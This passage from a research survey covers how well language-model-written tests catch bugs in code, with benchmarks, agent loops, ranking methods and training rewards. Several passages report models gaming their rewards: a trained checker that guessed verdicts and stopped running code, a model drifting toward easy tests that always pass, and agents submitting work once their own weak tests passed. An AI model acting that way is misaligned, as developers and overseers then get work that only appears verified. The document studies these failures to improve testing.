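Among methods that use a correct program, the share of wrong programs caught ranges from 71% to 91%. So a correct program isn't enough if the inputs are poor, and EvalPlus barely beat the method that doesn't use one. The 91% may be too high, because SAGA seems to have used the same collection of wrong submissions that the researchers scored it on. The version that uses only correct solutions avoids this problem and still beats random inputs by 7 points. Both versions need a supply of human solutions like those on contest sites, which most developers don't have.

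The two measures can give very different impressions. The full version of SAGA caught 91% of wrong programs, but in two thirds of the tasks it missed at least one. Each task had about 41 wrong programs, so if the misses were independent, SAGA would have missed at least one in 98% of the tasks. The misses must therefore cluster on certain tasks.

### Why random inputs stop helping

On TCGBench, the share of wrong programs caught levelled off as Ma and colleagues added more random inputs. They explain this with a formula from survey statistics. Let *p* be the average chance that one test catches a wrong program, and let *ρ* be the average correlation between tests. Then *n* tests are worth only about

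*n*′ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent tests, and the share caught is roughly 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*′</sup>. With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.05, for example, 50 tests catch 78% and 100 tests catch 83%. However many tests there are, the formula never gives more than 88%.

The formula describes the curve well, but testing can go past the limit it gives. If each new random input has even a small chance of triggering a bug, enough inputs will eventually trigger it. The curve flattens because the common bugs are found first and the generator very rarely triggers the rest. For bug B, for example, narrowing the range of values would help more than adding another hundred lists.

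Another option is to mix generators from different models. Ma and colleagues measured the share of tasks for which a test suite caught every wrong program, averaged over suites of up to 50 tests. On Codeforces problems, this average was 0.20 for random tests from DeepSeek V3, 0.17 for those from Qwen2.5-72B, and 0.26 for a mixture of the two.

TC-Bench and TCGBench both use programs written by people. Ma and colleagues found that mistakes in model-written programs are much more alike than human mistakes, and that existing model-written tests missed human bugs more often than model bugs. The same tests may therefore catch a larger share of bugs in AI-written code than they do on these benchmarks, but perhaps only when the test writer doesn't share the mistake.

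### Properties and examples on 16 faulty functions

Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) compared input-output pairs with property-based tests in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*. They ran the standard solutions to 164 small Python tasks from the benchmark HumanEval on a much larger set of tests, and 21 solutions failed. They dropped five of those tasks because their descriptions were ambiguous and kept the other 16. They present this as a study of AI-written code, but these solutions are the benchmark's own.

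Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 468 input-output pairs and 146 property-based tests. The researchers removed the faulty ones by hand and counted a bug as detected if a remaining test failed or ran for more than 15 seconds.

| Detected by | Functions |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of test | 9 |
| Only property-based tests | 2 |
| Only pairs | 2 |
| Neither | 3 |

Each kind detected 11 of the 16 bugs, and together they detected 13. A statistical test found no difference between the two, but with 16 functions only a very large difference would have shown up. A result of 11 out of 16 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 41% to 89%.

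Tanaka and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of test complement each other. That is plausible, but a second batch of input-output pairs might also have caught some of the bugs that the first missed, and the study did not include one as a control.

In all four cases where only one kind succeeded, the inputs made the difference:

- A slow function for Fibonacci numbers timed out on property-based tests, which went up to the 100th number. The pairs stopped at the 35th.
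- A function that checks the keys of a dictionary ignored some of them. Random dictionaries exposed this, while the hand-written ones did not.
- A function that replaces spaces with underscores returned one underscore instead of two for a string of two spaces. One of the pairs used exactly this string, but the string generator never produced it.
- A function that chooses between two values depending on whether a number is prime went wrong for zero and negative numbers. The pairs included 0, -1 and -7, but every property-based test started at 1.

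The Fibonacci test checked only that the result is never negative, which is true of the slow function. The test caught the bug because it timed out, and an input-output pair for the 100th Fibonacci number would have done the same. Both kinds of test missed three other bugs, also because of their inputs. Two appear only with larger integers than any test tried, and the third only with a particular combination of 0 and 1.

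The clearest difference was in the tests that the researchers discarded, which made up 10% of the pairs and 5% of the property-based tests. At least one pair was wrong for 12 of the 16 functions, while at least one property-based test was wrong for only 5. Part of this gap arose because each function had about 29 pairs and only 9 property-based tests. Without the researchers' filtering, a developer using pairs would have had false alarms on most of the functions.

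### Newer models

None of these three comparisons includes a model from 2026. Current models solve far more contest problems than GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, so they should write correct brute-force solutions more often. That would bring ALGO's results closer to LCB's, though brute force would still be too slow to produce outputs for the largest inputs.

More recent experiments cover other kinds of program and don't compare input-output pairs with generators. Naziri and colleagues compared two methods for writing property-based tests, Agentic-PBT and PropTest-AI, on their ten large programs. Agentic-PBT covered more branches on seven of the ten with Claude Opus 5, and on all ten with GLM-5.3-Flash. So the choice of method still affects coverage with 2026 models, though coverage is a poor guide to how many bugs the tests detect.

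*QTestBench* (2026) scores tests that five models wrote for quantum computing programs. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on one set of tasks, with bug detection scores of at least 0.80 out of 1. The models' tests were generally better at accepting correct programs than at rejecting wrong ones. On TC-Bench, by contrast, correct programs failed more than two thirds of the directly written pairs. Wrong expected outputs may therefore be less of a problem for newer models, and weak tests may now be the bigger one, but the tasks are too different to be sure. Even in *QTestBench*, the tests for one challenge accepted correct programs only 47% of the time on average.

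## Letting the tester run code and revise its tests

A model that writes its tests in one answer can't find out whether its generator runs, whether the inputs are legal or whether they vary enough to expose a bug. A coding agent, meaning a model that can run programs and read the results, can check all of this and revise the tests before handing them over. (Agentic-PBT works this way.)

### The loop

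For the `largest_sum` task, an agent might go through these steps:

1. It writes a generator for 200 lists of one to four values between -1,000 and 1,000, and runs it.
2. It counts the lists in which a value comes back after a gap. About nine times in ten there are none, so the batch can't expose bug B.
3. It narrows the range to between -3 and 3 and runs the generator again.
4. It writes a faulty solution on purpose, such as the shortcut that restarts its total at every repeat, and compares its outputs with those of a brute-force solution.
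5. If the outputs never differ, it adds inputs aimed at that mistake and checks again.

A model that answers only once may choose the narrow range, but if it doesn't, it can't detect the mistake. A single missing bracket can also leave it with no inputs from that generator.

### Looking for bugs that official tests missed

Xie and colleagues had five coding agents write tests for contest problems, then used the tests to look for bugs in programs the contest site had accepted. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two open-source agents, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, both with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

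Each agent saw the task description and one accepted human solution, but not the official tests or the programs to be judged, so it couldn't target a particular program's mistakes or copy them. It could submit up to 50 inputs per problem and didn't have to supply the expected outputs.

The problems were 106 medium-difficulty tasks from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. For each task, the researchers took the first 200 C++ programs that had passed the official tests, or all of them if there were fewer, for a total of 20,375.

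### From a failed test to a certified bug

If one of these programs fails a new test, the test may be wrong. Xie and colleagues therefore put every failure through several checks, which they call a certification chain:

1. Eight accepted solutions, none of them near copies of each other, run on the input. Their majority output becomes the expected one. The solution that the agent saw is among the eight, but it can't form a majority alone.
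2. The failing program runs again several times and must fail in the same way each time.
3. A larger group of accepted programs also votes. If most of them side with the failing program, the researchers withdraw the finding. Brute-force solutions settle the remaining disputes.
4. A validator, which a model wrote from the description alone, must accept the input.

For the Codex agent, the checks reduced the count as follows:

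| Programs that passed the official tests | Number |
|---|---|
| Failed on the agent's tests | 736 |
| Did not fail again when rerun | −7 |
| Other accepted programs sided with them | −125 |
| Differed only by rounding | −15 |
| Certified as buggy | 589 |

Of the 125 withdrawn findings, 123 came from a single problem, on which the eight chosen solutions were outliers among 200. So even eight accepted programs can agree on a wrong answer.

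The 589 buggy programs make up 2.9% of the sample and cover 74 of the problems. Most gave wrong answers, and 44 crashed. One program, which looks for repeated pieces of a string, returned 0 for "aa" when the right answer was 1. The researchers later had a model write a separate solution for each of the 74 problems, and all 589 programs still counted as buggy after this check. On one problem, though, the new solution was based on the same misreading of the description as the buggy programs, so the researchers settled the question by brute force.

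Each of the five agents certified between 514 and 597 buggy programs, and together they certified 906. No single agent found more than two thirds of the total, so a second agent is worth running even if the first one is good.

Only illegal inputs had broken the 1,094 submissions mentioned earlier. Counting them would have more than doubled the apparent total from the 906 that survived. None of them came from the Codex agent. Some of these programs may still be buggy, because the researchers didn't ask the agents for legal replacement inputs.

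These results also matter for experiments that treat any accepted program as correct. A single reference solution would have confirmed only 92.5% of the 589 bugs, while three confirmed all of them.

### Bugs that the official tests already catch

Finding a few hundred bugs that the official tests missed doesn't make the agents' tests better. Xie and colleagues also ran both sets of tests on 26,682 programs that the official tests had originally rejected for wrong answers or crashes, leaving out those rejected for timeouts.

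| Tests | Buggy programs caught |
|---|---|
| Official | 93.6% |
| Five agents | 91.9% to 93.2% |
| Random inputs, same number as the agents | 82.7% |

Every agent came within 1.7 percentage points of the official tests. The official figure is below 100% mainly because it excludes timeouts, which is how the official tests caught most of the remaining programs. Counting timeouts would raise the official figure to over 99%, and would presumably raise the agents' figures too.

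The official tests still caught 1,136 programs that the Codex agent's tests missed. A site that already has good tests should therefore add the agent's inputs to those tests instead of replacing them.

### New problems without official tests

The AtCoder problems are old enough that the models may have seen them in training. For a second experiment, Xie and colleagues used the 41 Codeforces problems from 2026 described earlier, all newer than the training data of the agent's model, Claude Opus 4.8. They collected 1,964 attempts by various models, of which 596 compiled and passed the sample tests. Of these 596, 63 were buggy.

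The evaluation compared the agent with reproductions of earlier methods, using the same model for every method that needed one. Three accepted human solutions supplied the expected outputs, and only legal inputs counted.

| Method | 1 input | 5 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22% | 57% | 85% | 95% |
| CodeContests+ | 21% | 53% | 73% | 81% |
| EvalPlus-style changes to existing inputs | 12% | 38% | 63% | 71% |
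| CodeContests | 8% | 25% | 40% | 51% |
| Random inputs | 18% | 27% | 38% | 45% |

With 50 inputs, the agent missed 3 of the 63 programs and CodeContests+ missed 12, a lead of 14 percentage points for the agent (95% confidence interval 3 to 33). With 20 inputs, the interval includes zero.

The percentages are relative to a pool that contains only bugs found by at least one method. Suppose another 20 of the 596 programs had bugs that every method missed. The agent's share would then fall to 60 out of 83, or 72%, and that of CodeContests+ to 61%, but the order of the methods would stay the same.

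The agent's own finds didn't bias the pool in its favour, because each of the 63 programs was also caught by at least one other method. The agent therefore exposed no bug that all the other methods had missed.

The results depended heavily on the accepted solutions. As a check, the researchers let model-written programs vote on the expected outputs for 1,795 of the agent's inputs. For 15 of those inputs, a wrong answer got more votes than the accepted solutions' output. The experiment doesn't show how well the agent would do without accepted solutions.

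### What the loop adds

An agent may do better than a single model call because it can run code, or just because it gets more attempts. To find out, Xie and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with single calls to the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both got the problem description, one accepted solution, nearly the same checklist of input types and a limit of 50 inputs. Both could submit a generator, but the single call got no feedback on what its generator produced. The comparison covered 19 problems with 62 buggy programs, and the researchers made four separate calls for each problem.

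| Source of the 50 inputs | Buggy programs caught |
|---|---|
| One call, average of four | 66.5% |
| A mixture of the four calls | 79.0% |
| The best of the four calls for each problem, chosen with hindsight | 85.5% |
| Agent | 90.3% |

The agent beat the average single call by 24 points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 42.

Illegal inputs explain a little of the 24-point gap. Between 92% and 98% of a single call's inputs were legal, compared with 99.5% of the agent's. More importantly, 3 of the 76 calls produced no legal inputs, so they caught nothing. These three failures probably account for only 3 or 4 points, unless those problems had more than their share of the buggy programs.

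Mixing inputs from the four calls closed about half the gap without raising the limit of 50, so more sampling explains much of the agent's lead. The remaining lead of 11 points has an interval from -10 to 34, so it could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't equalise computation, and the agent may have done better because its many steps used more of it.

A better mix of strategies could account for the rest. Maximum-size inputs made up 41% to 55% of the single calls' legal inputs and 18% of the agent's, so the agent had more room for other kinds. Xie and colleagues had a model label what the Codex agent did on the 106 AtCoder problems. According to the labels, the agent built inputs around a trap specific to the problem on all 106, also tried extreme sizes or shapes on 104, and ran a random generator many times on 52. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because there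 are no such labels for the single calls.

Letting the agent check its inputs against faulty solutions seems to make little difference. In a separate experiment on 24 problems from TestCase-Eval, the agent could have a tool write such solutions and see which ones its inputs broke. After the first five inputs, each extra input caught another 2.6% of the real wrong submissions on average, compared with 2.5% when the tool was switched off.

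Xie and colleagues call this the "no feedback" control, but the agent could still run its generator and the accepted solution and see the results. The control therefore doesn't contradict the agent's lead over single calls, and the agents in both Codeforces comparisons also worked without the faulty solutions. The researchers report only the control's later gains, so the tool may still have helped with the first few inputs. But in Liang and colleagues' placebo test, shuffled feedback did about as well as real feedback, which also suggests that models gain little from being told which faulty programs an input caught.

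Running code made a clearer difference in a harder task. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a task description and a program that might be correct, but no accepted solution. The model had to judge the program and, if it found a fault, write code that prints an input on which the program fails. Qwen3.6-35B produced such an input for 16% of the buggy programs when it answered directly and 41% when it could run code.

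On a set of programs with bugs that a site's standard tests had missed, about 90% of the model's inputs were legal whether or not it could run code, so legality can't explain that gain. But when it could run code, the share of legal inputs that broke the program rose from 16% to 59%, presumably because it could try an input on the program before submitting it. It also wrote about six times as much text on these programs, so longer reasoning may have contributed.

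The loop helps only if the model uses it to run tests. Deng and colleagues trained the same model with reinforcement learning to make an agent called Arbiter. In one trial run, they rewarded it only for the right verdict. Because 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could do well by guessing, and its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one. In the final version, most of the reward for rejecting a program depended on giving a legal input that broke it, and Arbiter broke 63% of the buggy programs. But GPT-5.5 broke 82% in a single answer without running any code, so using a stronger model can help more than adding a loop.

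### Agents that attack one program at a time

An agent that never sees the programs writes one set of tests per task. Arbiter instead studies each program, and so does the Hacker, one of four cooperating agents in *Solvita*, a system for solving contest problems. The Hacker works in rounds:

1. An analyst reads the program and can run short pieces of Python or C++ to test a suspicion, such as whether a number will overflow. If its report is too weak, it has to run a test before it can submit another.
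2. The report names the suspected bug and suggests one of three attacks: a special case, a very large input or a hash collision.
3. A model writes a generator for the attack. If the generator doesn't compile or the validator rejects its input, the model lists what to fix and edits only the lines concerned.
4. If the program survives, the Hacker tries another attack. After three rounds it treats the program as safe.

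Most successful attacks came in the first two rounds, and rounds after the third rarely found anything new.

*Solvita* also has a fixed set of tests for each task, with outputs that come from a reference solution written by a model. The table compares these tests with the Hacker on programs whose official verdicts were known. Each cell gives the share of wrong programs caught, then the share of correct programs accepted.

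| Model | Fixed tests | Hacker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4%, 96.8% | 87.6%, 92.9% | 92.8%, 96.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.8%, 96.1% | 85.2%, 91.8% | 90.6%, 95.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.9%, 95.2% | 82.7%, 90.5% | 88.1%, 94.1% |

The Hacker caught 5 to 6 points more of the wrong programs than the fixed tests did, but it also rejected more correct ones. The two combined rejected fewer correct programs than the Hacker alone. That couldn't happen if the system rejected every program that failed either one, so the fixed tests or their reference solution probably help filter out some of the Hacker's false alarms.

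False alarms are a bigger problem without a reference. On the harder problems in Deng and colleagues' benchmark, Arbiter accepted only 67% of the correct programs.

Seeing the program does help the tester find more failures. In one case, Arbiter examined a program that had passed all the official tests of a US contest. It compared the program with a brute-force solution, fixed an error in its own test code, and then ran 2,000 random cases without finding a wrong answer. It then considered speed and noticed a loop whose running time grows with the square of the size of the largest group of identical entries. With 200,000 identical entries, the loop needs 40 billion steps, and the program ran out of time.

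A good general set of tests might have included that input, since making all values equal is a standard extreme case. It would be less likely to trigger a hash collision, because the input has to match the particular hash in the program. The Hacker is weakest at mathematics, and all three attacks often miss bugs that depend on number theory or combinatorics because the analyst doesn't recognise them.

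The main drawback is the number of tokens required. The Codex agent typically wrote about 30,000 tokens per AtCoder problem, or roughly 3 million for all 106, and its tests could then check any number of programs. Arbiter writes 35,000 to 47,000 tokens for every program it examines, so checking the 20,375 accepted programs would take at least 700 million.

The cost depends on the model. Deng and colleagues estimate the output cost per program at about half a cent for Arbiter and $1.13 for Claude Opus 4.8, or about $90 and $23,000 respectively for the whole AtCoder sample. Xie and colleagues report that *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of attacking full-score submissions one by one at $100,000 a year.

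Such an attack takes little enough compute for a developer to try on a single program. With many candidate programs, it makes sense to run one shared set of tests first and attack only the programs that pass, as *Solvita* does.

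## Acting on a passed or failed test

A developer who runs a model-written test learns only whether the program passed or failed. How much that result should change the developer's confidence in the program depends on how often such tests fail buggy programs and how often they fail correct ones.

### What one result is worth

On the unseen Codeforces programs, the harnesses from the model that Liu and colleagues trained had a true bug rate of 37.9% and an invalid test rate of 26.8%.

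A buggy program fails every harness counted as finding a true bug, so it fails at least 37.9% of the time. It may also fail some or all of the invalid harnesses, so the maximum is 37.9 + 26.8 = 64.7%. A correct program should behave like the reference program and fail about 26.8% of the time.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 programs are buggy and each one faces a single harness.

| Result | Buggy programs | Correct programs | Share buggy |
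|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 152 to 259 | 161 | 49% to 62% |
| Pass | 141 to 248 | 439 | 24% to 36% |

The first row comes from 152 / (152 + 161) = 49% and 259 / (259 + 161) = 62%, and the second from 141 / (141 + 439) = 24% and 248 / (248 + 439) = 36%. A failure raises the probability of a bug only from 40% to between 49% and 62%, and a pass lowers it only to between 24% and 36%.

The true value is probably nearer the more informative end of each range. The buggy programs in this set agree with the reference on most inputs, so a harness that wrongly rejects the reference will usually reject the buggy program too, unless the harness contains the same bug.

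The 26.8% figure is the least reliable one here, because Liu and colleagues measured it on tests written against buggy programs. The rate for correct programs could be lower or higher.

The probability that a failed program is buggy depends heavily on the starting probability. If only 10% of programs are buggy, a failure raises the probability to just 14–21%, and about four failures in five are false alarms. A second failure from a separately written harness is further evidence of a bug. Starting from 40%, two failures would raise the probability to 57–80% if the harnesses' errors were independent, but two harnesses from the same model may well misread the task in the same way.

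### Before rejecting a program

With numbers like these, a tool that discards every program that fails a test will discard many correct ones. Investigating the failure first usually takes little effort.

Suppose a harness reports that `largest_sum` returned 6 for `[2, 3, -1, 2]` instead of 5. The tester can delete one element at a time, keeping a deletion whenever the program still fails. (Hypothesis, the Python tool for property-based tests, does this automatically.) Deleting the 3 leaves `[2, -1, 2]`, for which the program returns 3 instead of 2, and after any further deletion the program passes. A person can quickly tell which answer is right, because the only way to reach 3 is to use both 2s. The tester also has to run each shortened input through the validator, or the deletions may end at an illegal input such as `[]`.

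A second oracle, preferably of a different kind, can confirm the failure without human review. In this example, the 3 must be wrong because it exceeds 2, the sum of the distinct positive values.

### Choosing among several programs

A tester with several candidate programs doesn't need to know whether any one of them is correct, only which is most likely to be. *CodeT* chooses by looking for agreement between programs and tests. It runs every program on every input-output pair and puts programs that pass exactly the same pairs into one group. The score of a group is

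number of programs in the group × number of pairs they pass,

and the method returns any program from the group with the highest score.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three programs that should return the square of a number. Two pass the same three pairs, for a score of 2 × 3 = 6. The third passes four pairs but is alone in its group, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4 and loses. In a real case, a group of 61 correct programs passed 218 pairs, and a group of 30 that got a boundary condition wrong passed 226. The score favored the correct group, whereas counting passed pairs alone would have favored the other.

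In 2022, with the strongest Codex model, this raised the share of HumanEval tasks solved by the chosen program from 47.0% to 65.8%. On the much harder CodeContests problems, the share rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested CodeT on seven newer models, with ten programs per task. On LiveCodeBench, CodeT raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 61.1%, while always picking a correct program when there was one would have reached 70.4%. Qwen3-14B gained only 0.2 points.

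Their own method generates no tests. It drops programs that fail the examples in the task description, then uses a solver to search for inputs that make the remaining programs give different outputs. It picks a program from the largest group in which the search found no differences. This method reached 64.7%, though some of its lead may come from the examples, which CodeT was designed to work without.

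*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses CodeT's idea and uses the agreement to judge which tests are invalid, so it needs no reference program. It then discards those tests.

### Why ranking tolerates wrong tests

If a rule rejects any program that fails a test, one wrong test rejects every correct program. Ranking programs by how many tests they pass is less sensitive to a wrong test, because incorrect programs usually fail it too.

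Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this holds for the simpler method of choosing the program that passes the most tests. Let *c* be the share of tests that are correct, *a* the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and *b* the chance that it passes a wrong one. A correct program passes all the correct tests and none of the wrong ones, so it earns *c* points per test on average. A wrong program earns *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*. The correct program's average lead per test is the difference,

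μ = *c*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *c*)*b*.

Adding more tests makes the right choice more likely if μ is positive and the wrong choice more likely if μ is negative.

In one of their experiments, *a* was 36.5% and *b* was 9.1%. With those rates, μ is positive as long as more than 13% of the tests are correct. If wrong programs passed every wrong test, *b* would be 100%, and more than 61% of the tests would have to be correct. The bound from Xu and colleagues in the comparison of pairs and harnesses assumes this worst case. The lower threshold helps explain why HarnessLLM's tests could still improve the choice among eight programs even though many of the tests were invalid.

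The value of *b* is high when programs and tests share a mistake. One HumanEval task is to add the first and last values in a list, but the description is worded so clumsily that some programs added up the whole list. Four programs with this misreading passed 138 pairs, while three correct ones passed 158. CodeT scored the misreading at 552 (4 × 138) and the correct reading at 474 (3 × 158), so it selected the misreading.

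CodeT ranked the wrong group of programs first on 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, even though an early Codex model had written a correct program for each. Chen and colleagues attribute about 80% of these cases to the model's failure to understand the task description.

### Repairing a program

Tests can do more harm in repair than in ranking, because the model changes the program to fit them. Suppose a developer has fixed both bugs in `largest_sum`, but the test suite contains the wrong pair `[1, 2, 1] -> 4`. The correct program fails this test, and a model told to make all the tests pass will put bug B back. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that when models debugged with their own tests, some correct programs failed, and some faulty ones passed and so went unrepaired.

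*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much test quality matters in real projects. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests to decide whether a fix works. One agent wrote a test from the issue and the buggy code. If the test failed on the buggy code, as it should, the system kept it unchanged while a second agent revised its fix up to five times in response to the test's output.

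The table shows the results when the same untrained Qwen3.5 model, with 35 billion parameters, made the repairs. The middle column is the share of issues for which the test failed on the buggy code and passed on the project's real fix.

| Source of the test | Test fits the real fix | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No test | | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen3.5 model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5 after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
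| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | | 69.4% |

The agent did worse with bad tests than with no tests, even though it had extra attempts when it had tests. Checking that a test fails on the buggy code can't prevent this, because a test with a wrong expected output also fails on that code. The agent was free to submit a fix that still failed the test, but apparently it didn't do so often enough.

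The gains from good tests are somewhat harder to interpret because the extra attempts used more computation than the run without tests. The gains also depend on the task. When GPT-5.6 made the repairs using tests it had written, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, its score rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although the hidden tests would have raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that issues in SWE-bench Pro involve more separate behaviors, while each generated test covers one.

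### Do agents' own tests improve their fixes?

When an ordinary coding agent writes its tests and its fix in the same session, the benefit of the tests is hard to find. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares six models on the same 500 issues. Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 74.4% of the issues and wrote new test files for 84%. GPT-5.2 fixed 71.8% and wrote new test files for only 2.4%.

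When told to write tests, GPT-5.2 did so for nearly every issue and used 20% more output tokens, but it still fixed 359 issues. These included 27 it had failed with the original prompt, which offset 27 it no longer fixed. When told not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking fixed 13 fewer issues and used 49% fewer input tokens, while DeepSeek V3.2 fixed 9 fewer and used 33% fewer.

None of these differences in fixes is statistically significant, but each condition had only one run per issue, and the interval for Kimi includes a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests.

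Many of these test files check very little. For the issues it fixed, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and 5 that check one. The agent has to notice for itself when a printed value is wrong.

Agents built around tests do better than ordinary agents. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests to reproduce a bug and uses them to diagnose it. It beat the ordinary agents with every model tried, by 8.0 to 8.9 points on average on SWE-bench Pro, but it cost $0.64 per issue, compared with $0.40 to $0.52 for the ordinary agents. *REAgent* (2026) reports better fixes even though only 23% to 46% of its tests were correct on average. Both systems change more than the tests, so the tests may account for only part of the improvement.

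In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied what happens when nobody checks an agent's work. They gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code left by the previous one. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains. They submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code.

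When the agent learned from an outside check that its work had failed and got one chance to repair it, the completion rate rose from 51% to 59%, even though the message didn't identify the fault. However, the message came from hidden tests, which are more reliable than model-written ones. The share of chains in which an earlier test broke at some point also rose, by between 3 and 9 percentage points, presumably because some repairs damaged working code.

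### Rewarding a model in training

Tests can also supply the reward when a model learns to write programs. A wrong or weak test then affects everything the model learns from that task.

CURE, the method in Wang and colleagues' paper on ranking, trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each task, the model writes 16 of each, and the system runs every program on every test. CURE uses tests already known to be correct instead of a reference program, and treats a program as correct if it passes them all.

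A program's reward is the number of known tests it passes. A generated test's reward depends on the programs:

- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose 10 of the 16 programs for the `largest_sum` task are correct, two have only bug A and four have only bug B. The last column shows a simpler reward, which is 1 if all the correct programs pass and 0 otherwise.

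| Test | Correct programs | Wrong programs that pass | CURE's reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 1]` → 3 | pass | 2 of 6 | 4 | 1 |
| `[1, 2, 3]` → 6 | pass | 6 of 6 | 0 | 1 |
| `[1, 2, 3]` → 5 | fail | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| `[1, 2, 1]` → 4 | fail | 4 of 6 | −4 | 0 |

Under the simple reward, the easy test in the second row earns as much as the one that catches bug B. Easy tests are also safer to write, so the model increasingly writes tests that nearly every program passes. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with the simple reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of its correct tests and 14.7% of its wrong ones. With CURE's reward, the figures were 36.5% and 9.1%. CURE also penalises the test in the last row, which favours the programs with bug B, more heavily than the one in the third row, which is wrong but favours no program.

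After training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 81% of its tests right on LiveCodeBench, up from 36%. Using these tests to choose one of 16 programs gave a correct program 50.5% of the time, up from 45.1%, but that gain came from better programs. Selection added 10.0 points over a single program after training, compared with 11.6 before. On harder Codeforces problems, the tests did improve selection, which added 13.8 points after training, up from 5.2.

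Wang and colleagues also trained another model using only a finished CURE model's tests as the reward. It improved about as much as it did with known tests, so tests written by a good model may be able to replace known ones. But the CURE model had itself learned from known tests, which somebody had to produce.

In *Themis* (AAAI 2026), Ye, Liu and colleagues measured the harm weak tests do in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 10,000 tasks from KodCode, a synthetic dataset with few and easy tests. The average reward quickly climbed to nearly 1, because wrong programs passed too. The training method relies on differences between the rewards of programs for the same task, so the model soon had almost nothing left to learn from.

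| Training | LiveCodeBench | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 57.2% |
| Random KodCode tasks | 16.4% | 56.7% |
| KodCode without easy or thinly tested tasks | 17.5% | 57.7% |
| The same kind of selection, with Themis tests | 19.4% | 58.8% |

Themis has a model write an input validator and an input generator, and a correct program supplies the outputs, so it can't produce tests for tasks that lack a correct program. The last two rows are the fairest comparison, and there the better tests raised the score by 1.9 points on LiveCodeBench and by 1.1 on average. These gains are small and have no published margin of error, but the near-perfect rewards on the random tasks are clear evidence that wrong programs passed the original tests.

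Tests can also accept programs that are correct but much too slow, which Ye and colleagues call "slow positives". Rewarding a model for these programs gives it no incentive to find faster algorithms.

### When the test writer shares the mistake

The calculation at the start of this section used tests from a model that hadn't written the programs. When the same model writes both, a pass is worth less. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, a model's tests detected about 14% of the bugs in the same conversation as the program, and 25% in a new one with only the description. Suppose, generously, that these tests never fail a correct program. If 40% of programs are buggy beforehand, a pass lowers that to

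(0.4 × 0.86) / (0.4 × 0.86 + 0.6) ≈ 36%

in the first case and 33% in the second. The bugs in that experiment were fairly hard to find, so a pass would mean more for ordinary ones.

Individual tests are even weaker. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the fixed version. A long list of passed tests can therefore include very few that could have detected the bug.

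Having a second agent write the tests helps only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's misunderstanding. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that it can pick this up from the first agent's code, explanation or tests. Asking the model whether the finished code is correct is no substitute for testing it. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, models that judged whether an implementation was correct were right 53% of the time.

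A test that the project's developers wrote earlier, or a case that a user has worked out by hand, is stronger evidence than a test from the model because it doesn't repeat the model's misunderstandings of the task. These tests can also miss bugs, and even the official tests on programming contest sites accept some buggy programs.

A pass can mislead even when the program is correct. *Who Verifies the Builder?* describes an agent that implements a whole task properly but tests only the parts it was thinking about. If a later change breaks one of the other parts, the tests will still pass.
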